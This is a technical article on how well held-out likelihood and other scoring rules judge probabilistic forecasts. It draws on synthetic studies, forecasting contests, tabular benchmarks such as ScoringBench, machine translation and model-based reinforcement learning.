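### Four metrics against the true distribution

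Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues compared NLL with three other measures of predictive uncertainty, scoring the true distribution alongside two trained models. Calibration error is a weighted sum of squared differences between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Spearman's correlation compares the ranking of the predicted uncertainties with the ranking of the actual errors. AUSE, the area under the sparsification error curve, also evaluates this ranking and is zero when the ranking is perfect. To compute it, the analyst removes test points in order of predicted uncertainty, tracks the average error of the rest, and compares the resulting curve with the one produced by removing the points with the largest errors first.

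The most instructive of the four synthetic datasets has two branches, $y = 0.5 \pm \cos(2\pi x)$, with noise of width 0.05. One model was an ensemble of five networks, reduced to a single Gaussian for each input. The other was an energy-based model, which can represent a density of any shape.

| Forecast | AUSE | Calibration error | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, one Gaussian | 0.007 | 0.0229 | 0.81 |
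| Energy-based model | 0.582 | 0.0018 | −0.65 |
| True distribution | 0.518 | 0.0001 | −0.79 |

The ensemble's AUSE is nearly perfect, even though its forecast misses both branches. The ensemble predicts 0.5 everywhere, so its error is about $|\cos(2\pi x)|$. Its predicted width is about the same, so the rankings by error and by width agree. NLL and calibration error both rank the true distribution first and the ensemble last. The best single Gaussian for each input has an expected NLL of about 0.78, so nearly all of the ensemble's 1.6-nat deficit comes from having only one peak.

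The ranking measures also have trouble with constant noise. When the noise was the same for every input, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.592 and the energy-based model had a slightly better 0.571. With such noise, no forecast can identify which points will have large errors. A measure that can score a model better than the true distribution is a poor guide to how well a model fits the whole distribution, though it can still be useful for a robot that only has to decide which predictions to discard.

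To see how much test data each measure needs, the researchers used test sets of 8 to 65,536 points from the dataset with varying noise. Calibration error settled fastest, followed by AUSE, NLL and Spearman's correlation. They also averaged each measure over 100 independent test sets of each size and saw no meaningful bias beyond 64 points. For the mean NLL of a fixed model, any apparent bias must be due to chance, because the expected value of an average doesn't depend on the number of points. A target with heavier tails would need more points for a stable score.

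They finished with a realistic task, estimating how far each pixel shifts between two camera views. Adding noise to the images raised the average error from 1.0 to 5.5 pixels. Calibration error fell from 0.27 to 0.17 and AUSE from 0.16 to 0.10, both apparent improvements, while the NLL more than doubled. Calibration probably improved because the original forecasts were too wide and the errors grew to match that width. The paper attributes the wide forecasts to the training method.

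Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues prefer calibration error overall because its best value is known to be zero, which makes it easier to interpret than the NLL. But like the PIT check, it can't detect a model that ignores its inputs. The camera experiment is another reason not to use calibration error alone.

### Training by NLL

Likelihood is often used both to train a model and to test it, and knowing the truth helps to separate problems with training from problems with testing. Seitzer and colleagues trained networks on a simple sine curve, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$, with noise of width 0.01. Networks trained on squared error fit the curve well after about 100,000 updates, while those trained on the Gaussian NLL still fit it poorly after ten million.

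The gradient of the NLL with respect to the predicted mean is $(\mu - y)/\sigma^2$. Where the network doesn't yet fit the curve, it predicts a large width $\sigma$ to cover its errors, which shrinks the gradient that would correct the mean. A region with a predicted width of 0.3 gets 1/900 the weight of one with a width of 0.01. Seitzer and colleagues proposed β-NLL, which multiplies each point's loss by $\sigma^{2\beta}$ and treats that factor as a constant when computing gradients. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives the ordinary NLL, and $\beta = 1$ gives the mean the same gradient as squared error. They recommend 0.5 as a starting point. They still advise monitoring the model with the ordinary NLL, since the weighted loss doesn't reflect the model's quality.

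β-NLL is now a common point of comparison, for example in *CAAL* (2026), a paper on atmospheric data. The underlying problem is still a research topic. *Beyond Homoscedasticity* (2026) analyses the same suppressed gradient in datasets where some target values are rare.

Regier found that β-NLL made little difference on the 200-dimensional Gaussian problem, where the difficulty is instead that the network overfits the mean. Its errors on the training data are therefore too small, and it learns its widths from those errors. Noise regularization is one remedy, but Regier instead splits the data into ten parts, trains networks to predict the mean for each part from the other nine, and then fits the distribution of the resulting errors. With ten networks averaged for each part, the held-out log-likelihood was −126.2, only 3.4 nats below the exact posterior, and the variance ratio was 1.00. In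 this example, the method with the highest score also had the most accurate mean and the right spread.

### From simulations to real data

A constructed example can prove that two measures may disagree, but it can't show how often they do. Deshpande and colleagues chose their examples to produce contradictions, so the number they found can't be used to estimate how common contradictions are in practice.

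Results also depend on settings the researcher picks. Regier's method has a large advantage with 200 unknowns and a negligible one with two, and there would be no reason to use it if the simulator were fast enough to supply fresh data at every training step. Kristoffersson Lind and colleagues had 100,000 training points for a single input, far more than most real problems offer. Their synthetic data also contain no repeated values or recording errors, so a ranking that holds there could fail on a table of rounded prices. Simulated data can still contain outliers, and Regier left out one of ten repetitions of the harder problem because a single test pair, far outside the range of the training data, dominated the variance ratio.

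Exact probabilities can often be computed only for small problems, and the ranking of methods can change with problem size. *Soft information from neural-network logits and correlation-aware matching gaps* (2026) studies quantum error correction, where a decoder estimates the probability that errors have corrupted the stored information. On the smallest code, the exact probabilities are known, and a neural network came close to them. On larger codes they can't be computed, and a conventional matching method did better than the network, with a log-loss of 12.7 thousandths of a bit per run against 17.0 in one case. The researchers could detect this reversal from the log-loss alone, but not how far either method was from the exact probabilities.

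An analyst can make a simulation more like a real problem by keeping the real inputs and drawing new targets from a fitted model. The analyst can then refit the competing methods to the simulated data and compare their estimates with the known density. This shows whether a test set of the available size could distinguish the methods. But the known density includes the fitted model's errors, so a method that makes the same errors will look better than it should.

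## Competitions and benchmarks on real data

With real data, nobody knows the true density, so researchers can compare models only by their scores. Competitions test a score more severely than ordinary research does, because entrants read the rules and submit whatever raises their rank.

### The 2005 uncertainty challenge

For the Evaluating Predictive Uncertainty Challenge of 2005, Joaquin Quiñonero-Candela and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers to submit whole distributions instead of single predictions. The organizers set two classification and three regression tasks. They scored the regression entries on hidden test targets, using NLPD and the squared error of the predicted means.

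Some target values occurred many times, so entrants could keep improving their NLPD by narrowing the spikes of density they placed on those values. If two entrants both used spikes, one could score better than the other just by submitting narrower ones.

Jukka Kohonen and Jukka Suomela won one of the regression tasks and then criticized the scoring in *Lessons Learned in the Challenge*. They agreed that a score should be proper, but pointed out that a proper score doesn't guarantee that a contest finds the best method for practical use. They argued that a score sensitive to distance, such as the CRPS, would avoid many of the problems with NLPD. Their argument is convincing for targets with repeated values, but less so for targets whose distributions have several separate peaks, where the CRPS has its own faults.

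Even under a proper score, an honest forecast may not win a contest, because it has the best score only on average and the winner is chosen on one particular test set. Suppose the targets are standard Gaussian, and three entrants submit Gaussians with the right mean and standard deviations of 0.97, 1 and 1.03. The narrow forecast wins if the average squared target in the test set is below about 0.97, and the wide one wins if it is above about 1.03.

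| Test rows | Width 0.97 wins | Width 1 (correct) wins | Width 1.03 wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 43% | 17% | 40% |
| 10,000 | 2% | 97% | 2% |

With a small test set and a prize only for first place, entrants do better by gambling slightly than by submitting what they believe.

### An improper score in the flu contests

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs FluSight, a contest in which teams forecast measures such as the percentage of doctor's visits that involve flu-like illness. Teams used to spread their probability over bins 0.1 percentage points wide. Until the 2018–19 season, the organizers used a multibin log score, which is the logarithm of the total probability in the correct bin and the five bins on either side. A forecast thus got full credit for probability within about half a percentage point of the truth, a rule that was easy to explain to health officials.

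In *On the multibin logarithmic score used in the FluSight competitions* (2019), Johannes Bracher showed that this score is improper. It takes the log of the forecast probability summed over 11 neighbouring bins. That sum is 11 times a moving average of the forecast, so the multibin score equals the ordinary log score of a smoothed forecast, plus a constant. Teams expect the best score when the smoothed forecast matches their beliefs, which gives them an incentive to submit a forecast sharper than those beliefs.

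In an extreme case, a team believes 11 adjacent bins are equally likely and all others are impossible. Reporting this honestly gives an expected score of −0.30, because the window around an outer bin contains only some of the probability. If the team instead puts all the probability on the middle bin, the window always contains that bin and the score is always 0. The gain is smaller for more typical beliefs. A team whose belief is a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points does best by reporting a standard deviation of about 0.4, which raises its expected score by roughly 0.025 nats.

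Fixed, wider bins would give credit for some near misses without rewarding false precision, but not for those just across a bin boundary. When US researchers began collecting Covid-19 forecasts in 2020, they asked for quantiles instead and used the weighted interval score, which averages interval scores and approximates the CRPS.

### Limits on density at Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where people forecast events and quantities, such as a future price. It scores continuous questions by log density. Under the scores that Metaculus introduced in 2023, if the outcome must lie in a known range, the basic score is

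$$50\,\ln\frac{q(y)}{u}$$

where $u$ is the density of a uniform forecast over that range. The site limits how high or low a forecast's density can be. The best possible score is about 183 and the worst about −230, which correspond to densities 39 times and one hundredth of the uniform density.

A maximum density stops forecasters who all expect the same round number from outscoring each other with ever narrower spikes. A minimum density avoids the flaw in clipping a score, because the forecast itself has to keep some probability everywhere. However, these limits prevent forecasters from fully reporting very precise beliefs, even when they have good reason for them.

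### Foundation models on 39 datasets

The choice of score and the way the software computes it affect results even in research benchmarks, where no prize encourages people to game the score. Izbicki and Rodrigues compared three tabular foundation models with older methods on 39 real datasets with 5 to 563 inputs. Two were versions of TabPFN, one with extra training on real tables. The third, TabICL, also predicts without fitting to the new table but outputs quantiles instead of bin probabilities. The older methods included linear models with a fixed distribution shape, tree ensembles, mixture density networks, normalizing flows and CatMLP, a small neural network that predicts bin probabilities.

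The foundation models had the lowest CDE loss on most datasets. The table also gives the best average rank among the foundation models and the best among the other methods. An average rank of 1 would mean first place on every dataset.

| Training rows | Datasets | Datasets where a foundation model was best | Best average rank, foundation models | Best average rank, other methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
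| 50 | 39 | 32 | 2.2 | 6.6 |
| 1,000 | 39 | 36 | 2.1 | 8.4 |
| 20,000 | 16 | 12 | 2.7 | 4.4 |

The foundation models' lead is smaller at 20,000 rows, probably because the other methods then have enough data to learn what the foundation models learned in their earlier training. At 50 rows, the best of the other methods was a linear model with Student t errors, which has few parameters to estimate.

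Held-out likelihood gave a similar picture for TabPFN. Its two versions led at every training size, with average ranks of about 1.9 at 1,000 rows. TabICL's position depended much more on the score:

| Score | TabICL's average rank, 1,000 rows | TabICL's average rank, 20,000 rows |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| CDE loss | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Held-out likelihood | 3.8 | 4.3 |

At 20,000 rows, TabICL had the best average CRPS rank, but a normalizing flow ranked above it on likelihood, with an average rank of 3.9.

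These results are strong evidence that the TabPFN models produce good densities on data of this kind. The significance tests ignored the pairing of scores on the same test rows, so they were stricter than necessary. The comparison with the older methods is less certain. Izbicki and Rodrigues tried eight random settings for each of the more flexible methods and kept the one with the best CDE loss, so the likelihood results come from models tuned on a different score. Their mixture density network had one hidden layer of at most 64 units and at most five components. More careful tuning might narrow the gap, especially on likelihood.

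The foundation models were weakest on calibration. The TabPFN versions' average ranks on the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic worsened from 4.4 to 4.6 at 50 training rows to between 7 and 9 at 5,000 rows or more. With that much data, mixture density networks were usually the best calibrated, but they had a worse CDE loss than TabPFN. A user who needs accurate coverage might therefore rank the methods differently from one who needs the best density. Recalibrating TabPFN's forecasts, as Izbicki and Rodrigues suggest, could give both.

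### Turning quantiles into a density

TabICL's ranks probably differ between scores because of how the researchers obtained its density. They took 199 quantiles, at probabilities 0.005, 0.010 and so on up to 0.995, joined them into a cumulative distribution and computed its slope numerically. If $Q_k$ and $Q_{k+1}$ are neighbouring quantiles, the density between them is roughly

$$q(y) \approx \frac{0.005}{Q_{k+1}-Q_k}$$

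In the middle of a standard Gaussian, neighbouring quantiles are 0.0125 apart, so a tiny error in one changes the density noticeably. If each quantile has an independent error with standard deviation 0.003, the distance between neighbours in the middle varies by about a third, and the density becomes jagged. When the forecast is scored directly from the formula, its average log-likelihood falls by about 0.03 nats, more than the gap between the two methods in *AutoStan*. Its expected CRPS, about 0.56, rises by less than 0.00001, because the cumulative probabilities are still almost exactly right.

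The log score therefore penalizes roughness that someone reading intervals off the quantiles would never notice. Smoothing reduces the roughness, but then the analyst's choice of smoothing affects the score.

Quantiles also leave the tails unspecified. If a forecast stops at the 0.5% and 99.5% quantiles, 1% of outcomes will fall outside them even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Giving those outcomes zero density makes the held-out log-likelihood minus infinity. A minimum density of $10^{-10}$ keeps the score finite, but for a standard Gaussian target the average is still about 0.2 nats lower than under the true density. A better tail rule would avoid most of that loss without changing the model's quantiles.

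### Turning samples into a density

Some models, including many Bayesian ones, produce only simulated values. The usual way to get a density from these values is to put a small bell curve on each one and average the curves, which requires choosing a width for them. Suppose a forecast consists of 100 draws from a standard Gaussian, the largest draw is 2.5, and the outcome is 4. The true log density at 4 is −8.9. The estimate is about −11 with a width of 0.42, which comes from a common rule of thumb, and about −116 with a width of 0.1.

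If that outcome were one of 1,000 test rows, the narrower width would lower the held-out likelihood by about 0.1 nats through that row alone. Comparing a sample-based model with a mixture density network by likelihood therefore partly tests the smoothing method, so the results should include the width and how it was chosen. The CRPS can be computed without choosing a width.

### Turning bins into a density on a grid

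Izbicki and Rodrigues converted TabPFN's output by drawing straight lines between 200 grid points and then rescaling the result. This works well for smooth forecasts but can go badly wrong for a forecast with a narrow spike, because TabPFN's bins can be much narrower than the gap between grid points.

For example, suppose a target is uniform between 0 and 1, except that 5% of its values are the same number. A model with 5,000 equal bins predicts this correctly by putting the extra 5% in one bin, where the density is about 251, compared with 0.95 elsewhere. Neighbouring grid points are about 25 bins apart, so usually none falls near the spike and the conversion deletes it. If a grid point lands on the spike's centre, the straight lines between grid points spread that height over a much wider interval. The spike's area becomes 1.26 instead of 0.05, and after rescaling it holds 57% of the probability.

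| How the density is computed | Log score at the repeated value | Held-out likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| Exact staircase | 5.5 | 0.23 |
| On the grid, spike missed | 0 | 0 |
| On the grid, point on the spike's centre | 4.7 | −0.56 |
| Uniform forecast without a spike | 0 | 0 |

The same correct forecast can therefore score better than, the same as, or much worse than one that ignores the repeated value. TabPFN's actual bins vary in width, so the sizes of the errors in the benchmark would be different. A grid also limits how high a density can get, as a floor on component widths does.

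This could affect one of the benchmark's findings. On a dataset of Black Friday purchases, whose targets cluster on certain values, CatMLP had a lower CDE loss than TabPFN even with 20,000 training rows. Izbicki and Rodrigues conclude that the foundation model has a structural disadvantage on such targets. But CatMLP used between 30 and 100 equal bins, each wide enough to contain a grid point, while TabPFN's bins can be narrow enough to fall between grid points. Scoring both models on their exact step-function densities would show how much of the gap comes from the conversion to the grid.

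### Targets with few distinct values

On a dataset of handwritten digits, the target is the digit, so it takes only a few values. With 50 training rows, CatMLP beat TabPFN by concentrating its probability on those values, but the gap disappeared by 500 rows.

A density score has little meaning on such a target. Every test row falls on a repeated value, so making the spikes a thousand times narrower adds 6.9 nats per row, compared with 0.35 when only 5% of the targets repeat. Good and poor predictions of the digit differ by much less. Treating the task as classification and scoring the probability of each value makes more sense.

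Benchmark designers therefore often remove these datasets. *ScoringBench* now excludes any dataset whose target has fewer than four distinct values, and describes this rule as a screening heuristic. The rule removed two datasets whose targets had three values each. An earlier version, from May 2026, excluded only datasets whose target had two.

The threshold of four is too low to solve the problem, because the benchmark still includes wine quality, which tasters grade in whole numbers, and the age of abalone, which biologists measure by counting rings. A more useful check would be the share of test rows whose target value also appears in the training set, which would also flag a continuous target with many zeros.

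### Rankings under three scores

The October 2026 version of *ScoringBench* compares 51 models on 101 datasets. Landsgesell and colleagues divide each dataset into five parts and test on each part in turn, with at most 2,400 training rows and 600 test rows. They rank the models on each dataset and average the ranks. The table shows results for some models under the CRPS, the 90% interval score and RMSE.

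| Model | Mean rank, CRPS | Mean rank, interval score | Mean rank, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| EXAONE Tabular | 8.7 | 8.6 | 8.6 |
| TabPFN-3 | 8.7 | 10.3 | 9.9 |
| TabICLv2 | 14.1 | 12.6 | 15.9 |
| TabPFN-2.6 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 18.1 |
| TabICLv2 with conformal adjustment | 32.0 | 33.7 | 23.2 |
| Mixture density network | 41.3 | 37.7 | 42.2 |
| Forest diffusion flow | 41.4 | 45.8 | 35.5 |

EXAONE Tabular and TabPFN-3, both foundation models, came first and second under all three scores. A version of TabPFN-2.5 fine-tuned on the continuous ranked logarithmic score came third each time. The lower ranks varied more between scores. TabPFN-2.6 ranked higher on RMSE than on either uncertainty score, so its means are more competitive than its distributions. The forest diffusion flow, which generates samples with tree ensembles, ranked ten places lower on the interval score than on RMSE.

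The conformal adjustment uses past errors to make a model's intervals cover the right share of outcomes. It worsened TabICLv2's mean rank on all three measures. Landsgesell and colleagues explain that TabICLv2 is already trained on a proper score, so an adjustment aimed at coverage disturbs a distribution that was already good.

Not all of these differences are statistically significant. With 51 models and 101 datasets, two models' mean ranks under one score must differ by roughly eight to pass the benchmark's significance test. The gap between TabPFN-3 and TabICLv2 is smaller than that. The foundation models' lead over the mixture density network is far larger, although the limit of 2,400 training rows favours them. In the other benchmark, with 20,000 rows, mixture density networks were much closer.

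The benchmark also reports effect sizes, which are negligible for most of the leading models. The effect sizes are hard to interpret because they compare raw scores across datasets whose targets have different units.

Other design choices seem to matter less. When Landsgesell and colleagues replaced ranks with standardized scores, which preserve the size of the differences between models, the two orderings correlated at 0.99 for the CRPS and 0.81 for the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic. Limiting the datasets to between 1,000 and 8,000 rows also left the rankings similar.

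### A benchmark without the log score

The current list of metrics in *ScoringBench* doesn't include the ordinary log score. The nearest substitute is the density power divergence with $\beta = 0.01$:

$$\int q(z)^{1.01}\,dz - 101\,q(y)^{0.01}$$

For ordinary outcomes this loss is almost the NLL plus a constant, but it differs when the density is extremely low. Ignoring the integral term, the loss is about 40 higher for an outcome with a density of $e^{-50}$ than for one with a density of 1, whereas the NLL is 50 higher. For an outcome with zero density, the loss is 101 higher instead of infinitely higher. A histogram with an empty bin therefore gets a bad score but can still be ranked.

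This is a practical choice for a benchmark with so many kinds of output, and the score remains proper because it comes from a proper family. But a penalty of 101 is still very large: in a test set of 600 rows, one outcome with zero density raises the average by about 0.17, enough to outweigh a real difference between two good models. Only the smoothing of the forecasts limits the reward for a spike in the density.

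The published tables cover only the CRPS, the interval score and RMSE, with the other measures on a website. None of these three uses a density, so the tables don't show how much a ranking by held-out likelihood would differ. It may differ, since the May version reports that further training of TabICLv2 on the CRPS improved its CRPS but not its log score.

### Training on one score and testing on another

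In a companion study, Landsgesell and colleagues examined whether training on a score produces the best model for that score. They fine-tuned (continued training) one pretrained version of TabPFN with different loss functions and tested each resulting model on the *ScoringBench* datasets.

One family of losses in the study is the β-energy score, which raises the distances in the energy score to a power $\beta$ between 0 and 2. With $\beta = 1$ it equals the CRPS. A lower $\beta$ gives large errors less weight, and as $\beta$ approaches 2 only the mean of the forecast matters.

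The study illustrates the effect with forecasts of a sine curve between −3 and 3. Each forecast gives one number per input, so its score is the average of $|\text{error}|^\beta$. One forecast is off by 0.1 everywhere, and another is exact except between −0.2 and 0.2, where it is off by 2.

| Forecast | $\beta = 0.2$ | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off by 0.1 everywhere | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
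| Off by 2 on a short stretch | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.27 |

The ranking reverses at a $\beta$ of about 0.9. The choice of $\beta$ determines whether the score penalizes a rare large error more than a constant small one, and which error is worse depends on the use. The log score can't separate these two forecasts, because both put all their probability on single points and miss some outcomes.

One would expect the model that trains on a score to do best on it, but that often wasn't the case. The model fine-tuned with $\beta = 0.5$ was among the best for every $\beta$ used in testing, while models trained with larger values didn't consistently lead on their own score. The leaderboards in *ScoringBench* show the same thing for other losses:

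| Fine-tuning loss | Mean rank, CRPS | Mean rank, interval score | Mean rank, RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.2 | 17.8 | 19.3 |
| CRPS | 12.7 | 13.7 | 15.8 |
| Continuous ranked logarithmic score | 11.1 | 10.7 | 12.6 |
| 90% interval score | 19.7 | 15.5 | 20.2 |
| Squared error | 14.8 | 15.9 | 14.1 |
| Cross-entropy | 18.4 | 18.4 | 19.6 |

Training on the interval score improved the intervals, but training on the continuous ranked logarithmic score improved them more. It also gave a lower RMSE than training on squared error. A score can therefore suit evaluation and still give a poor training signal. The interval score depends on only two quantiles per row, so each row provides little information about the rest of the distribution.

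Cross-entropy is the log score on TabPFN's bins, and fine-tuning on it changed the ranks very little. The original TabPFN trains on the same kind of loss, so there may have been little left to gain. None of the table's columns measures likelihood, so the table doesn't show that likelihood is a bad training objective in general.

Squared-error training reduced RMSE by only about 1% on average, and under the density power divergence it gave smaller gains or made the forecasts worse. Landsgesell and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the loss from that of the training budget or other settings. They suggest tuning the training loss like any other setting, but letting the purpose of the forecast determine the evaluation score.

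### When the log and Brier rankings barely agree

In *Choosing a Strictly Proper Scoring Rule* (2013), Edgar Merkle and Mark Steyvers found a much larger disagreement between scores on forecasts of world events. Landsgesell and colleagues report that the rank correlation between the Brier and log scores was only 0.15, although both are strictly proper.

Very confident mistakes can produce such a difference. Suppose two people forecast 100 yes-or-no questions, and each favours the right answer 98 times. The bold forecaster always gives the favoured answer a probability of 99.99%, and the cautious one always gives it 90%.

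| Forecaster | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average log score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Bold, 99.99% | 0.020 | −0.18 |
| Cautious, 90% | 0.026 | −0.15 |

The bold forecaster does better on the Brier score because each mistake adds at most 1 to the total penalty. Under the log score, each of the bold forecaster's two mistakes adds 9.2 nats, which outweighs the small gains on the other 98 questions.

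The figure of 0.15 is far below the correlation of 0.991 that Bickel found between log and quadratic marks in Stanford exams. A likely reason is that agreement between scores depends on how much the competitors differ in skill. Almost any proper score puts competitors in roughly the right order when some are much better than others, but when they have similar skill, their ranks depend mainly on how each score treats a few bad mistakes. The models in *ScoringBench* range from weak to excellent, which helps explain why the top and bottom of its tables are so stable.

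Across the benchmark's models and datasets, Landsgesell and colleagues found that scores based on densities agreed more with each other than with energy scores such as CRPS. Reporting held-out likelihood with CDE loss is therefore a weaker check than reporting it with CRPS. For example, a density spike on a repeated value would artificially improve both likelihood and CDE loss.

### A test on half a million galaxies

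Redshift estimation is a useful test because astronomers need the whole distribution and have a lot of data. Izbicki and Rodrigues used about 500,000 galaxies from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey, with five brightness measurements as inputs. They trained the TabPFN models on up to 50,000 galaxies, the most these models could handle, and the other methods on up to the full 500,000 where a run took less than an hour.

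With 50,000 galaxies, TabPFN had a better CDE loss, CRPS and held-out likelihood than any other method achieved with any amount of data. Its CDE loss was about −10.8. A Gaussian forecast with the correct width $\sigma$ has an expected CDE loss of $-0.28/\sigma$, so this value corresponds to a width of about 0.026 in redshift. The methods it beat included FlexZBoost, which was designed for redshift estimation.

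This result is more convincing than a lead on likelihood alone because three scores with different weaknesses agree. Heavy penalties for a few outliers could explain a lead on likelihood, but they would affect the CDE loss and the CRPS much less. TabPFN's calibration was also competitive with that of the best other methods, though that would be weak evidence by itself. In the study by Schmidt and colleagues, the control method, trainZ, did well on similar checks while giving every galaxy the same forecast.

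## Whether a higher likelihood makes a model more useful

Astronomers use the whole redshift distribution, so a density closer to the truth helps them directly. Many other models have a narrower purpose. A translation system has to produce one good sentence, and a robot's model of its own motion has to lead to good actions. Researchers in translation, control and language modelling have checked whether models with higher held-out likelihood also do better at such tasks. They often do, but there are large exceptions.

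### When the task depends on a small part of the target

Suppose a user cares about only one feature of the target, such as whether a translated sentence contains the word "not". Call the feature $t$. Since the sentence $y$ fixes the value of $t$, the log score splits into two parts:

$$\log q(y\mid x) = \log q(t\mid x) + \log q(y\mid t, x)$$

The first part scores the feature, and the second scores everything else in the sentence. A nat counts the same in either part, whether or not the user cares about what that part scores.

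For example, suppose model A gives the correct choice of whether to include "not" a probability of 0.95, and model B gives it 0.5. Model B loses 0.64 nats relative to A on that choice. If B also gives each of 30 other words a probability 2.5% higher than A does, it gains 0.74 nats. B then has the higher likelihood, although it is no better than chance at telling a statement from its opposite. A yes-or-no feature contains at most 0.69 nats of information, while a whole sentence can easily contain 40.

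### Machine translation

*On the Discrepancy between Density Estimation and Sequence Generation* (Lee, Tran and colleagues, 2020) compares likelihood with translation quality on five language pairs. It measures quality with BLEU, which counts how many short word sequences a translation shares with human reference translations.

They tested three families of model. Transformers generate a sentence one word piece at a time, with each piece depending on the ones before it. The other two families sample a set of hidden variables and then generate all the word pieces at once, which is several times faster. One samples the hidden variables from a simple Gaussian distribution, and the other samples them from a normalizing flow.

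Within a family of models, likelihood was a good guide to BLEU. The two measures ranked Transformers of different sizes in the same order wherever there was more than one to compare. Across checkpoints from a single training run, the correlation between likelihood and BLEU was 0.93 for a Transformer, 0.83 for a Gaussian model and 0.68 for a flow model.

Likelihood was a poor guide when comparing models from different families. These are the results for English to German, with log-likelihoods that are evidently averages per word piece. The last two columns are for models trained by distillation, meaning on a Transformer's translations instead of human ones.

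| Model | Log-likelihood | BLEU | Log-likelihood, distilled | BLEU, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large Transformer | −1.35 | 29.4 | −2.13 | 28.3 |
| Large Gaussian model | −1.47 | 17.3 | −2.24 | 25.5 |
| Base flow model | −1.23 | 18.6 | −2.05 | 21.8 |

The flow model had the highest likelihood on all five language pairs, yet its BLEU score was 11 points below the Transformer's. Distillation lowered the Gaussian model's log-likelihood by 0.77 nats and raised its BLEU score by 8 points. Across the stages of distilled training runs, the correlation between likelihood and BLEU ranged from −0.76 to −0.90.

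Distillation can lower a model's held-out likelihood while improving its translations. Suppose a sentence has two equally common translations, "A B" and "C D". A model that chooses the two words independently gives each of the four combinations a probability of one quarter, so half of its random outputs are nonsense such as "A D". Its expected log score is −1.39. Training it on a teacher that always writes "A B" might raise the probability of "A B" to 0.99 and lower that of "C D" to 0.001. Its expected log score on human translations then falls to −3.46, but nearly everything it writes is correct. The score falls because the model fails to predict which of two good translations a human chose, which doesn't matter to a reader who needs only one.

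Some of the disagreement may come from the measurements. When scoring the Gaussian and flow models, Lee and colleagues gave them the true length of the target sentence, which the Transformers had to predict. If a length prediction is typically off by 3.5 word pieces, knowing the true length raises the log-likelihood by about 2.7 nats per sentence, or 0.1 nats per piece in a sentence of 27 pieces. This accounts for most of the flow model's lead over the Transformer in the table, but it can't explain why two models with such similar likelihoods differ by 11 BLEU points.

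BLEU also measures only a single output, found by approximate search. A flow model might give good translations a high probability without the search finding them. Extra search steps raised a distilled Gaussian model's BLEU on English to German from 23.2 to 24.9 but a flow model's only from 21.6 to 21.8, which fits this explanation.

I also think Lee and colleagues overstate one result. They report no correlation between likelihood and BLEU across the Gaussian and flow families, but before distillation, the base flow model beat the base Gaussian model on both measures for four of the five language pairs. The clear cases where the model with the higher likelihood has the lower BLEU score are between flow models and Transformers, and between the distilled models.

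### Control

In model-based reinforcement learning, a computer learns a model that predicts a system's next state from its current state and an action. A planner then uses the model to simulate many sequences of actions and carries out the one with the highest predicted reward. Training usually maximizes the model's likelihood on recorded transitions, without taking reward into account.

Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020), in *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, examined 1,000 models of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 models of a simulated running animal. Models with higher likelihood on data from expert runs tended to yield higher reward, but this trend broke down on data that covered the whole range of possible states. The choice of test set partly explains the difference, because the models had learned mostly from states on the way to the goal, and a planner that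 stays near those states rarely needs accurate predictions elsewhere.

The researchers also built a counterexample. They started from a cart model that earned a reward of 176 and searched for changes to its last layer that would lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The last layer holds only about 1% of the model's parameters, but changing it reduced the reward to 98 while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that two models with practically the same likelihood can differ greatly in usefulness. It doesn't show that ordinary training often produces such a bad model, since the researchers were looking for one.

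However, a planner may find such weaknesses on its own. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) points out that an agent may seek out the few states where an otherwise accurate model is wrong. Suppose a model's mean is off by three noise widths in 1% of the test states and exact elsewhere. By the earlier formula $d^2/(2s^2)$, this error lowers the log-likelihood by 4.5 nats in those states but by only 0.045 nats on average. A second model that is off by 0.35 noise widths everywhere ranks lower, because its average falls by 0.061 nats. But if the first model's error makes the bad states look rewarding, the planner will consistently steer towards them.

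Lambert and colleagues weighted transitions near an expert's path more heavily in training. The weight depends on the state and the action, not on the outcome, so the true density still has the best expected score. This weighting improved control when training data were scarce, but it requires knowing a good path in advance. Models trained only on points very close to that path did worse, because the planner sometimes strays from it.

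### Likelihood and reward on the Acrobot

In *Model-Based Micro-Data Reinforcement Learning*, Kégl, Hurtado and Thomas (2021) kept the planner fixed and varied only the model, so differences in reward had to come from the predictions. They used the Acrobot, a simulated pendulum with two links and a motor at the joint between them. The reward is the height of the tip.

Because a raw log-likelihood depends on the units, they reported a likelihood ratio:

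$$\mathrm{LR} = \exp\big(L_{\text{model}} - L_{\text{baseline}}\big)$$

Here $L$ is the average log density per time step and per target variable. The baseline is a set of independent Gaussians that ignore the inputs. A ratio of 100 means the geometric mean of the model's density at the observed values was 100 times the baseline's.

When the test data came from different behaviour than the training data, a few points with extremely low density dominated this average. Kégl and colleagues set a threshold of $1.47\times10^{-6}$, roughly the density of a standard Gaussian five standard deviations from its centre. They call this clamping, but their formula leaves out the points below the threshold, and they report the share of those points separately as an outlier rate. Leaving points out makes the score improper, as clipping does, so readers need both the score and the outlier rate. In one test,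 the outlier rate was 1.8% for a network with a fixed predicted width and 0.2% for a mixture density network.

The table shows four models that predicted the Acrobot's angles directly. The easy test data came from random actions, and the harder data from a planner that used a simple linear model. Ten-step $R^2$ is the share of the variance in the harder data that the model's mean prediction explains ten steps ahead. Reward is scaled so that random actions score 0% and the same planner with a perfect model scores 100%.

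| Model | LR, easy data | LR, harder data | Ten-step $R^2$ | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, fixed width | 27 | 3 | 0.04 | 22% |
| Neural network, fixed width | 54 | 25 | 0.48 | 61% |
| Neural network, one Gaussian | 424 | 120 | 0.13 | 73% |
| Neural network, ten Gaussians | 410 | 143 | 0.81 | 96% |

On the easy data, the networks with one and ten Gaussians had nearly the same likelihood, but their rewards were 73% and 96%. The difference in likelihood, between 424 and 410, is 0.03 nats per variable, which is within the margin of error.

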